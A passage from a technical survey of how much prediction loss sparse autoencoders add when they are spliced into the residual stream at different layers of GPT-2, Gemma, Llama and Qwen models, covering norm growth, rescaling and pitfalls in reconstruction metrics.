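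SAE width may also contribute to the higher loss in later layers. Bloom's training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, suggests that these layers might need larger SAEs, given how L0 grows with depth. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares eight SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. Increasing the width from 24,576 latents, which Bloom used, to 98,304 raised loss recovered from 0.975 to 0.980 against one ablation baseline and from 0.963 to 0.970 against the other. This reduced the unrecovered loss by about a fifth. A similar gain at layer 11 would lower Bloom's delta loss from 0.27 to about 0.22, still well above his plateau.

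The same experiments show that an L1 coefficient controls sparsity only loosely. The SAE with 24,576 latents had an L0 of 43, compared with 65 for Bloom's at layer 8, although both used the same coefficient, learning rate and number of training tokens. This may be because the two SAEs were trained on activations one block apart, or because the training code scaled the reconstruction error differently.

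### Later measurements on GPT-2 small

Most later work on GPT-2 small measures a single depth. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* uses SAEs at layer 8 because Gao and colleagues had chosen that layer. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) covers only layer 6. Such studies can improve the loss estimate at one layer, but they don't show how the loss varies across layers.

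Yin and Yu also worked at layer 6, but they ran an SAE from each of the two 2024 suites through the same evaluation, which makes a direct comparison possible:

| SAE | Blocks already run | Width | L0 | Delta loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, layer 6 | 6 of 12 | 24,576 | 51 | 0.142 | 0.165 |
| Gao and colleagues, layer 6 | 7 of 12 | 32,768 | 32 | 0.114 | 0.134 |

OpenAI's SAE is one block deeper and has fewer active latents, both of which should make reconstruction harder, but it increases the model's loss less. Its greater width may explain some of the advantage, and TopK training probably explains more. The gap of 0.028 is larger than any difference between layers on Bloom's plateau, so a curve combining layers from both suites would be meaningless.

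One follow-up, *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (Gurnee, 2024), tested Bloom's SAEs at every layer on 2 million tokens and compared each reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than the random vectors did, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer. Shrinkage did not explain the difference. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* later introduced a better baseline than purely random directions, and the SAE errors were not unusually damaging compared with that baseline.

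Gurnee also found that when an SAE did much worse than the random vector on a token at one layer, the SAEs at other layers tended to do so too. Some tokens in context are apparently hard for SAEs at many depths, and how common the token is in general made no difference. Part of the loss in a layer profile therefore depends on the text, and a sample with more of these tokens could raise the loss at every layer.

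Variance explained may also be a poor measure of reconstruction in the middle of GPT-2. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction holds 97 percent of the variance after block 6, so an SAE that captures this direction can score very well while reconstructing everything else poorly. On the original activations, one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs has an FVU outside the dominant direction that is 10.9 times its total FVU. After OpenAI's rescaling to unit length, the ratio is only 1.03, so OpenAI's normalised MSE is a fairer guide to reconstruction at these layers. Bloom trained on activations without this rescaling, so his variance column deserves more caution. The spliced losses are unaffected because they don't depend on how variance is measured.

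### One depth in GPT-4

OpenAI trained its GPT-4 SAEs at one depth, five sixths of the way through the network. Gao and colleagues report that splicing in their largest SAE raises GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Nothing they published shows whether splicing at other depths would raise the loss more or less.

They wanted a layer near the end of the network, which should contain many features, but not one already specialised for predicting the next token. This fit their experience with GPT-2 small, where early SAEs on the last layer were qualitatively worse than those at layer 8, so they used layer 8 for the rest of their GPT-2 experiments.

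In the sweep of GPT-2 small, delta loss was lowest at the start of the network, but later layers did better on most other measures. Single latents from later layers performed better across 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or identifying a language. Removing a latent at a later layer also affected fewer of the possible next tokens, which makes its role easier to isolate. Apart from delta loss, early layers did better only in how well simple token patterns described their latents. Choosing a layer fairly late in the network therefore means accepting some loss of prediction accuracy to get latents that are more useful to study.

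GPT-4's SAEs are five sixths of the way through the model, slightly later than the three quarters chosen for GPT-2 small. In Bloom's numbering for GPT-2 small, three quarters is layer 9, the last layer of his plateau, and five sixths is layer 10, where the loss jumps from 3.45 to 3.52. If loss varied with depth in the same way in GPT-4, moving its SAEs a little earlier would noticeably reduce the added loss. That is speculation, since GPT-4 is far larger and may follow a quite different pattern.

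Gao and colleagues used the same relative depth in every model, so they could compare models of different sizes that share GPT-4's architecture. With $k$ fixed at 32, the larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same normalised MSE. GPT-4's size may therefore explain some of the loss its SAE causes, even with 16 million latents. The group also lacked the compute to train that SAE to convergence, so longer training would have reduced the reported loss.

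OpenAI released its full suite of SAEs for GPT-2 small, so anyone can splice them in and remeasure the loss they cause at each layer. For GPT-4, it released only a tool for browsing the latents of the largest SAE. GPT-4's weights are not public either, so OpenAI would have to make the layer-by-layer measurements itself.

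## Layer profiles in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and later models

In GPT-2 small, splicing an SAE into the residual stream adds the most loss near the output. Larger models don't all repeat this pattern. In Qwen3-1.7B, the added loss jumps after the first few blocks and then falls gradually to the last layer. "Gemma Scope" reports that performance on Gemma 2 varies smoothly with depth, but doesn't say in which direction. "Llama Scope" plots the loss at every layer of Llama 3.1 without describing the shape.

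Most of these profiles appear only as plots. Exact values have been published for a few layers, including the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Gemma 2

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream after every block of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 blocks, and Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. Each layer has SAEs with about 16,000 latents and wider ones with about 65,000 latents in the 2B model and 131,000 in the 9B model. The team rescaled the activations by a constant at each layer and used the same learning rate throughout, so training was nearly the same at every layer for SAEs of a given width.

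Because each layer and width has SAEs at several sparsity levels, anyone can interpolate to a common L0. For example, the listing on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has six SAEs of the narrower width at layer 2 of the 2B model, with average L0s of 13, 24, 53, 141, 142 and 304. Interpolating on logarithmic axes between the SAEs at 53 and 141 gives an estimate for an L0 of 100:

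$$\Delta(100) \approx \Delta(53)^{0.35}\,\Delta(141)^{0.65}$$

Repeating this at every layer would produce a profile at equal sparsity. If the SAEs at 141 and 142 come from separate training runs, the gap between their delta losses would also roughly show how much two SAEs at the same layer differ by chance.

Lieberum and colleagues released their evaluation results, and their paper plots delta loss against L0 for selected, roughly evenly spaced layers in each model. They describe performance as consistent and smoothly varying throughout both models.

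This description rules out large jumps between the plotted layers, but it fits many profiles, including a loss that rises steadily towards the output, as in OpenAI's sweep of GPT-2 small, or one that falls steadily. A short stretch of high loss could also lie between two of the plotted layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, such a stretch covers only three of the 28 layers. At the same relative depth, it would cover layers 2 and 3 of Gemma 2 2B, or layers 4 to 6 of the 9B model. Ruling out such a stretch requires results for every layer at matched L0.

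Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives exact values for an SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 12, in the middle of the 2B model. The loss is 2.94 for the intact model and 3.05 with the SAE spliced in, so delta loss is 0.11. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions is 0.10.

The same page lists an ablation loss of 12.44, almost exactly the 12.45 that uniform guessing among Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens would give, as expected for a model without bias terms. If the ablation loss is the same at every layer, each percentage point by which a loss-recovered score for Gemma 2 2B falls short of 100% corresponds to about 0.095 nats of delta loss.

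For the 27B model, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at only three of the 46 layers, 10, 22 and 34, which are at relative depths of 0.24, 0.50 and 0.76. Layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model are at almost exactly the same depths, and the team trained SAEs there with the same width and number of tokens. The two models can be compared at these three depths, although the paper gives the 27B results only as a plot. Three layers can show a broad slope across the middle half of a model, but they do not cover the first and last quarters, where GPT-2 small had its lowest and highest losses.

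Comparing the two widths at every layer of the smaller models could also test Bloom's suggestion that later layers need wider SAEs. If he is right, the wide SAE should reduce the loss more at late layers than at early ones. But the narrow SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens and the wide ones on 8 billion, so layers where SAEs converge slowly would also improve more.

### Llama 3.1 8B

The Llama Scope suite is easier to compare across layers because its residual-stream SAEs were all trained with 50 active latents per token. He, Shu and colleagues trained two after each of the 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, one with about 32,000 latents and one with about 128,000. They later replaced the fixed count with a threshold, which barely changed L0 or reconstruction error when they tested the narrower SAEs at all 32 layers.

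L0 and width are therefore the same at every layer, so no interpolation is needed. L0 matches only approximately on other kinds of text. On documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length, average L0 rose to 55.

The drawback is that a suite with a single L0 cannot show whether layers would swap ranks at another.

He, Shu and colleagues plot delta loss for every SAE in the suite, but they discuss the results mainly by width and activation type. Wider SAEs add less loss at the same L0. They don't say whether the added loss is lowest in early, middle or late layers, and they include no table from which to work it out.

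The group also compared its TopK SAEs with L1-trained ones at layers 7, 15 and 23. At all three, the TopK SAEs matched or improved on the L1-trained SAEs' delta loss with an L0 of about 50 instead of 150. L1 training therefore probably causes more loss than TopK at many layers when L0 is equal, which makes values from Bloom's L1-trained suite for GPT-2 small a poor basis for judging Llama's.

He, Shu and colleagues give exact delta losses only for the wider SAE at layer 15. Its delta loss is 0.162 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.090, at the same L0, in the instruction-tuned version, which Meta trained further to follow requests. They tested the instruction-tuned model on chat histories from WildChat, a public dataset. They think the loss is lower because predictions on the chat data are more robust to the SAE's errors, and don't conclude that the SAE fits this model better.

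#### The last layer of the instruction-tuned model

The SAEs at nearly every layer transferred well to the instruction-tuned model, without significantly worse delta loss or L0. The exceptions were the two SAEs at layer 31, the last layer, where the reconstruction goes straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding. The group says these exceptions might be interesting but doesn't investigate them.

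A plausible explanation for the poor result at layer 31 is that these SAEs were trained on the original model's activations but tested on those of the instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning changes which tokens a model prefers, and those preferences most directly affect the stream after the last block. The result may therefore not mean that the last layer is unusually hard to reconstruct. An SAE trained on the instruction-tuned model's own activations at layer 31 might do as well as SAEs at neighbouring layers.

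Results on Qwen3-1.7B provide some support for this. He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs directly on the model's instruction-tuned version and found that recovery kept improving through the deeper layers, including the last. So the last layer of an instruction-tuned model is not always a problem, though Llama could still differ from Qwen.

The Gemma 2 results can't settle the question because they include no layer beyond three quarters of the way through the model. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the original 9B model added almost as little loss as SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model, but they trained the latter only at layers 9, 20 and 31.

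In the Gemma experiments, Lieberum and colleagues also found that splicing in an SAE sometimes improved predictions when they measured the loss on users' messages instead of the model's replies. They attribute this to instruction tuning, which trains a model to write good replies but not to predict what users will type. An instruction-tuned model's layer profile could therefore look quite different on prompts than on replies.

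### Gemma 3

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's larger suite of SAEs for Gemma 3, which covers every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, with target L0s of 10 and 100. Four layers in each model have a larger selection, with up to a million latents and target L0s of 10, 50 and 150.

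The team chose these four layers at about 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the way through each model. In the 1B model, which has 26 blocks, they are layers 7, 13, 17 and 22. Because the SAEs are placed at the blocks' outputs, their relative depths are slightly higher, at 0.31, 0.54, 0.69 and 0.88.

The new training loss makes it easier to reach the same L0 at different layers. The Gemma 2 SAEs paid a fixed charge per active latent, so their L0 depended on how useful extra latents were at each layer. The Gemma 3 SAEs pay for missing a target $L_0^*$:

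$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^*}\left(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^*\right)^2$$

The charge grows with the square of the distance from the target, which pulls SAEs at different depths towards the same L0.

SAEs in the same sparsity group may still differ in L0 from layer to layer. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a paper on instability in SAEs, reports that the public model cards give target ranges instead of single values, with about 10 to 20 for the sparsest SAEs, 30 to 60 for the middle group and 60 to 150 for the densest. If delta loss scaled with L0 as it did in Yin and Yu's measurements on Pythia-160M, a layer with an L0 of 60 would have about 1.7 times the delta loss of a layer with an L0 of 150 from sparsity alone. A layer profile built from this suite therefore requires measuring L0 at each layer. The middle group exists only at selected layers, so at most layers interpolation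 would have to span the wide gap between the sparsest and densest SAEs.

McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a few of the SAEs directly to preserve the model's predictions. Mixing these with ordinary SAEs in one profile would understate the prediction loss that ordinary SAEs cause at some layers.

The evaluation follows the Gemma 2 procedure. The paper plots the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity for the residual-stream SAEs of the 1B model and reports that a higher L0 and a greater width both improve fidelity. It has no table of delta losses by layer for any of the five models.

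The paper gives one piece of indirect evidence about depth. It includes sparse models that, unlike ordinary SAEs, cover several layers at once and can divide their active latents among them. The share of active latents going to each layer rose through the network and dropped near the end. L0 in Bloom's GPT-2 suite follows a similar pattern across layers. Both suggest that the number of latents needed for a good reconstruction grows with depth until shortly before the output. The Gemma 3 evidence is weaker because some of these multi-layer models reconstruct MLP outputs instead of the residual stream. It also concerns reconstruction rather than prediction loss, and in GPT-2 small reconstruction got easier near the end while prediction loss kept rising.

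### Qwen models

Two suites from 2026 cover Alibaba's Qwen models. The larger one, from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), would be well suited to measuring layer profiles. It has two TopK SAEs, one with $k = 50$ and one with $k = 100$, on the residual stream after every block of seven models. The models have 24 to 64 blocks each, which makes 544 SAEs in all. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, so researchers could also use the suite to test whether that design changes the profile.

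The Qwen Team's report, however, gives no layer profile. It focuses on uses of the SAEs, such as steering a model's behaviour, detecting toxic text and improving training, and has no section on the prediction loss that splicing them in causes.

The team removed activations with extremely large norms from the training data. These outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of a sequence. The SAEs may reconstruct such activations badly, since they rarely or never trained on them. Later tokens can attend to the first one, so replacing its activation with the SAE's reconstruction could lead to a much higher measured loss than leaving it unchanged.

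#### The profile of Qwen3-1.7B

The only profile of a later model that its authors describe layer by layer comes from the other suite. He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs after each of the 28 blocks of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, using 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They evaluated them on held-out text from the same source, in contexts of 1,024 tokens. They plotted the delta losses without giving numbers, but described the pattern in three parts:

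- At layers 0 and 1, the SAEs preserve most of the model's performance.
- At layers 2 to 4, they do markedly worse.
- From layer 5 to layer 27, they gradually improve again.

In relative depth, the difficult stretch runs from 0.11 to 0.18, and the improvement continues to the very end of the model.

In both Qwen3-1.7B and GPT-2 small, the SAEs cause little loss in the earliest layers. From about a fifth of the way through, the loss falls with depth in Qwen3-1.7B but stays level or rises in GPT-2 small. Unequal sparsity is unlikely to explain the fall, because all the SAEs in a given Qwen series had the same width and target L0. Chance is also less of a concern than in Bloom's suite, because He, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with two widths and two target L0s at each layer and mention no exception among these settings.

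The group reports that the fraction of variance explained is substantial at all depths and in every setting, so this metric doesn't reveal the difficulty at layers 2 to 4. The later blocks may be especially sensitive to errors made at those layers, or the SAEs may miss something there that contributes little variance but matters a lot for prediction. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

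He, Wang and colleagues suggest that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which the model mixes features more strongly. They point out that SAEs on MLP outputs have the same difficulty in these layers, so the cause probably isn't specific to the residual stream. They did not test this explanation experimentally.

The loss in Bloom's profile of GPT-2 small peaks after three blocks, close to the difficult stretch in Qwen3-1.7B, which comes after three to five. If both had the same cause, it would depend more on the number of blocks already run than on relative depth, because three blocks are a quarter of GPT-2 small but only a ninth of Qwen3-1.7B. But the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared pattern, because OpenAI's sweep of GPT-2 small has no such peak, and much of Bloom's could come from unequal L0 and chance in training.

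The same group trained SAEs for every layer of Qwen3-4B, with about 16,000 latents and a target L0 of 80. It also plotted their delta losses, but in discussing them it compared the residual stream with attention and MLP outputs and didn't mention a difficult early stretch. For Qwen3-8B, it trained SAEs only at layers 0 to 8, which would include any difficult early stretch, but it published no systematic evaluation.

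*Qwen-Scope* includes SAEs for every layer of the base version of Qwen3-1.7B. Another team trained these SAEs with a different method and on different text, so splicing them in would be a simple way to check the finding. If the loss also peaked at layers 2 to 4, the peak would almost certainly come from the model and not from one set of SAEs.

### Comparing the suites

These suites are hard to combine into one profile, because they differ in design and in what their creators published.

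| Suite | Model | Residual-stream layers | L0 | Delta loss by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | All | Several levels per layer | Plots for selected layers; evaluation results released separately |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22 and 34 | Several levels per layer | Plot |
| He, Shu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 50 | Plot for all layers; exact value for layer 15 |
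| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes | All | Targets of 10 and 100; more at four layers | Plot for the 1B model; no table |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 50 and 100 | None reported |
| He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | All | Targets of 80 and 160 | Plot and description in words |
| He, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | All | Target of 80 | Plot |

Midway through each model's layers, the available delta losses are fairly similar: 0.11 for Gemma 2 2B, about 0.14 for Bloom's SAE in GPT-2 small and 0.162 for Llama 3.1 8B. The similarity means little because the SAEs, tokenizers and evaluation texts all differ.

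The added loss can depend heavily on the text. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on several parts of the Pile, a large public text collection. The added loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual record of the European Parliament. They suspect that the SAEs did worse on Europarl because they were trained mostly on English text. Running the SAEs and Gemma 2 in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic had a negligible effect, so numerical precision is probably unimportant.

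It is safer to compare the shapes of the profiles than their heights, because each shape comes from one model and one evaluation. But only GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B have profiles described from the first layers to the last. The clearest pattern they share is a low loss after the first block or two. They differ most clearly near the output, where GPT-2 small has its highest loss.

| Relative depth | Pattern in more than one model | Pattern in one model |
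|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Low delta loss in GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B | None reported |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | None established | Marked rise at layers 2 to 4 of Qwen3-1.7B; the bump in GPT-2 small appears in only one of two sweeps |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Gradual change in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Qwen3-1.7B, with no common direction | Gradual fall in Qwen3-1.7B; level or rising loss in GPT-2 small |
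| 0.75 to 1 | None established | Rise to the highest loss in GPT-2 small; continued fall in Qwen3-1.7B |
| 1 (after the last block) | None established | Poor transfer of SAEs from Llama 3.1 8B to its instruction-tuned version |

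## How growing residual norms distort comparisons between layers

Layer profiles also depend on the length of the residual-stream vectors, which grows with depth and has little to do with how hard a layer is to describe. This length affects how many latents an SAE learns to use, which tokens count most in training, and how good the reconstruction looks by the usual measures.

### How fast the stream grows

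In GPT-2 XL, the 48-block version of GPT-2, the residual norm grows by about 4.5 percent per block. The rate is nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 41 and similar across many prompts. If it held for all 48 blocks, the stream would end up about 8 times as long as it started. An error of the same relative size would have about 68 times the squared length:

$$1.045^{48} \approx 8.3, \qquad 1.045^{96} \approx 68$$

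The residual norm should grow somewhat, since every layer adds its output to the stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, note that these outputs have the same expected norm at the start of training because each layer normalises its input. If the outputs also pointed in unrelated directions, the residual norm after $l$ blocks would be roughly proportional to $\sqrt{l}$, and its growth rate would fall from about 10 percent per block at block 5 to just over 1 percent at block 40. Later blocks therefore have to add outputs with larger norms to sustain growth of 4.5 percent per block.

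One proposed explanation for the growth is that old information is hard to delete. To remove it, a block would have to add its exact negative, but the block receives only the normalised stream and has no direct access to the stream's length. Writing new information 4.5 percent larger each time is easier, and makes the older information smaller in relative terms.

GPT-2 XL's weights partly support this. The norms of the matrices that determine what each attention head writes grow across layers at about the same rate as the norms of the attention outputs. From layer 30 to layer 43, the MLPs also produce outputs with steadily larger norms when given random inputs of a fixed norm. So the growth is at least partly built into the weights, but any explanation of why training produces it is still a guess.

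Not every model follows this pattern. In GPT-2 small, the residual norm grows faster than exponentially, and in some models from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, it falls over part of the network.

Residual norms also grow in newer models. Csordás and colleagues measured rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B on a small sample of mathematics problems. The outputs of its attention and MLP layers grew more slowly than the stream, so their relative contribution dropped sharply around the middle of the network and recovered only in the last few layers. Most models are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which discourages the larger outputs that later layers would need to match the stream's growth.

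Srivastava and Kanan (2026) write in *LayerRoPE* that residual norms commonly grow by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers. They also examined 16 models from nine families and found that the learned scales in the normalisation before the MLPs tend to grow with depth. These scales multiply both the signal and any reconstruction error, so increasing them all by the same factor doesn't change the relative error.

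*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that blocks can handle very long vectors because they normalise their inputs. Length still matters when a block adds its output to the stream, because the same update changes the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one, according to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026). An SAE trained on raw activations is more sensitive to length than a block is, because its training loss measures error in absolute units.

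Future models may have quite different norm profiles, so anyone training SAEs on a new model has to measure its norms first. Several designs limit norm growth, for example by normalising each layer's output before adding it (Peri-Norm) or by replacing plain addition with a learned combination of earlier outputs (Attention Residuals). LayerRoPE, which Srivastava and Kanan propose, increases the growth instead. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it gave the stream 4 to 100 times the variance of the standard version, and the model still reached a lower loss than the alternatives they tested.

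### What a fixed penalty does at different depths

Suppose the activations at two layers are identical except that those at the second are $s$ times as long. The same SAE would work at both if its biases, thresholds and latent activations were multiplied by $s$. With an L1 penalty, its training loss at the second layer is

$$s^2\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda s\|f\|_1 = s^2\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\|f\|_1\right)$$

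With an L0 penalty, the number of active latents doesn't change with scale, so the loss is

$$s^2\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_0 = s^2\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{s^2}\|f\|_0\right)$$

The factor in front of the brackets doesn't affect which SAE is best, so the effective penalty is $\lambda/s$ for L1 and $\lambda/s^2$ for L0. At the end of a network whose residual norm grows like GPT-2 XL's, a fixed L1 coefficient would have an eighth of its original strength, and a fixed L0 coefficient would have a 68th.

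These two numbers make the L0 penalty look far more sensitive to length than it is. Suppose a latent's direction is orthogonal to those of all the other active latents, and its ideal activation is $a$. Under an L1 penalty, the best activation is $a - \lambda/2$, so the latent activates only if $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. Under an L0 penalty, leaving the latent out adds $a^2$ to the loss and including it adds $\lambda$, so $a$ must exceed $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Both thresholds are fixed lengths, so if the stream is eight times as long, either penalty admits latents that are an eighth as large relative to the stream.

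*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* uses a fixed L1 coefficient. Bloom credits Georg Lang with pointing out that this coefficient encourages sparsity less in later layers because residual norms grow, which would explain why L0 rises with depth.

Bloom's figures fit this explanation well through most of the network. Dividing his L1 values by L0 gives the average size of an active latent, up to a constant factor. Between layers 1 and 9, this average stays between 2.4 and 2.9 while L0 rises from 15 to 71. A fixed cut-off applied to a growing stream would produce this pattern, with more active latents of about the same absolute size. But at layers 10 and 11 the average rises to 4.0 and 4.6, and fewer latents are active than at layer 9, which norm growth alone doesn't explain.

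Bloom also noted that variance explained still falls with depth. A weaker penalty should improve reconstruction, so the decline suggests that later layers are harder to reconstruct with a fixed number of latents.

TopK SAEs avoid the problem because $k$ sets the number of active latents whatever the scale of the activations. The activation norm can still affect how quickly they train. Common optimisers such as Adam take steps of about the same size whatever the scale of the loss, so biases need more steps to reach their final values when activations have larger norms. Gao and colleagues note that the learning rate of one bias should in theory grow with the norm of the data, but they found that a very wide range of learning rates worked in practice.

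### What rescaling corrects

The later suites rescale activations before training. Lieberum and colleagues scale the activations at each layer of Gemma 2 by a constant so that their mean squared norm is 1. They did this because the raw norms vary over multiple orders of magnitude, and a sparsity coefficient tuned at one layer would otherwise transfer poorly to another. Llama Scope, by He and colleagues, also uses one constant per layer, but sets the average norm to the square root of the stream's dimension, a norm of 64 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both groups fold the constants into the SAEs' weights after training so that the SAEs can run on the original activations.

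Gao and colleagues instead subtract the mean of each token's vector from its entries, then rescale the vector to unit length. They chose this partly because GPT-2's LayerNorm does almost the same thing to the stream as it enters the next layer.

| Rescaling | Used by | What it evens out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bloom | Nothing | Differences in norm between layers and between tokens |
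| One constant per layer | Lieberum and colleagues; He and colleagues | Average norm across layers | Differences in norm between tokens; the effect of a large mean or dominant direction |
| Unit length for each token | Gao and colleagues | Norm across both layers and tokens | Any direction that dominates most tokens; the original length, which the SAE doesn't model |

Scaling each layer's activations by a single constant still gives tokens with long vectors too much influence on training. If one token's vector is ten times as long as another's and both have the same relative error, the longer vector adds 100 times as much to the training loss. With the same L0 coefficient for both tokens, the sparsity penalty also does less to limit how many latents the longer vector activates.

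A few extreme tokens can distort the scaling constant. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026), a study of 16 models, found that the norm at the first position of Llama 3.1 8B peaks at layer 2, at 310 times the usual size. In a text of 1,024 tokens, one such vector would raise the root mean square norm almost tenfold, but the average norm by only 30 percent. A constant based on the root mean square norm would then shrink ordinary tokens to about a tenth of their intended length, while one based on the average norm would shrink them much less.

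Both groups prevented this by excluding special tokens, including the start-of-document marker, from the SAEs' training data. For the SAEs they trained on an instruction-tuned model, Lieberum and colleagues also excluded the tokens that introduce the user's message, which have much larger norms and are the same in every document.

Scaling by a single constant can also overcorrect. Delisle and Tan found that one direction holds 97 percent of the variance after block 6 of GPT-2 small. If the constant sets the total variance to 1, the other directions share only 0.03. An L0 coefficient would then penalize them about 33 times as heavily as at a layer with the same total variance but no dominant direction. SAEs trained there with the standard coefficient would probably use fewer latents and lose more of the stream's content, so the layer would look harder for SAEs than it is. Comparing layers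 at equal L0 removes most of this effect.

Scaling each token's activation vector to unit length gives every token the same weight in training. Gao and colleagues think this mainly reduces the importance of the first token in each sequence.

The drawback is that the SAE's input no longer contains the original length. Later blocks add outputs of their usual size, which would quickly outweigh a reconstruction of length 1, so a splice has to restore the length. If it copies the length from the original activation, each token receives one exact number that did not pass through the latents. SAEs trained on activations scaled by a single constant have to reproduce the length themselves, which puts them at a slight disadvantage compared with OpenAI's.

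### How the denominator affects reconstruction scores

Norms also affect the measures used to judge reconstruction. Llama Scope's "explained variance", unlike FVU, leaves the mean activation in the denominator. If $m$ is the mean activation's share of the average squared norm, the share that this measure counts as unexplained is related to FVU by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2} = (1 - m)\,\mathrm{FVU}, \qquad m = \frac{\|\bar{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2}$$

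An SAE can store the mean in its decoder bias, so reconstructing the mean takes almost none of its capacity. If $m$ changes with depth, the raw measure can therefore show a trend that comes entirely from the mean. Suppose FVU is 0.20 at two layers, but the mean accounts for 20 percent of the squared norm at the first and 80 percent at the second. Llama Scope's formula would give an explained variance of 84 percent at the first layer and 96 percent at the second, although the SAEs are equally good at reconstructing what varies between tokens.

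Subtracting the mean doesn't help with a direction that is very large on some tokens and small on others. Such a direction contributes to the variance, so it inflates the denominator of FVU as well. If it holds a share $v$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it perfectly, then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = (1 - v)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

where $\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}}$ is the fraction of the remaining variance that the SAE fails to explain. With $v = 0.97$, an SAE that reconstructed nothing else would still have an FVU of just 0.03.

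FVU also depends on the order of averaging. The standard formula sums the errors and variances of all tokens before dividing, but some evaluation code computes a ratio for each token and averages the ratios. For example, suppose 99 ordinary tokens each have a squared distance of 1 from the mean and a squared error of 0.3, while one extreme token has a squared distance of 10,000 and a squared error of 10. The standard FVU is 0.004, which looks nearly perfect. The average of the ratios is 0.297, much closer to the ordinary tokens' ratio of 0.3.

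The second method can also mislead, because a token very close to the mean has a tiny denominator and can produce an enormous ratio. In practice, the two methods often give roughly proportional results, but the constant of proportionality differs between layers. Either method can rank SAEs at a single layer, but a profile across layers should never mix them.

### A high score with a large loss in Pythia

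An experiment on the Pythia models shows how misleading the denominator can be. In *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, Ohagwu (2026) trained TopK SAEs at early, middle and late layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, using six values of $k$ from 8 to 256. Each SAE had 32 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions and was trained on 10 million tokens. Ohagwu spliced the SAEs into the models and evaluated them on 200 sequences of 256 tokens.

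He reported reconstruction as $R^2$, which is 1 minus the FVU. For prediction, he used a score of his own:

$$2 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(x_l \rightarrow \hat{x}_l)}{\mathrm{CE}}$$

The score is 1 if splicing leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it doubles the loss. It has no zero-ablation baseline, so its values are not comparable with the loss-recovered scores in other papers. At middle depth with $k = 8$, he found the following:

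| | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | Pythia-410M, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.807 | 0.961 |
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
| Variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
| Average relative error | 0.509 | 0.576 |
| Loss-preservation score | 0.340 | 0.235 |
| 95% interval for the score | 0.169 to 0.469 | 0.050 to 0.382 |
| Increase in loss from splicing | 66% | 76.5% |

The larger model's squared error is nearly four times the smaller model's. Its $R^2$ is close to 1, but it is higher than the smaller model's only because the variance in the denominator is 18 times as large. Relative error, which compares each token's error with the length of its own vector, is slightly worse in the larger model, in line with the loss.

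Most of the extra variance lies in one direction. Ohagwu measured the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the variance is spread over:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

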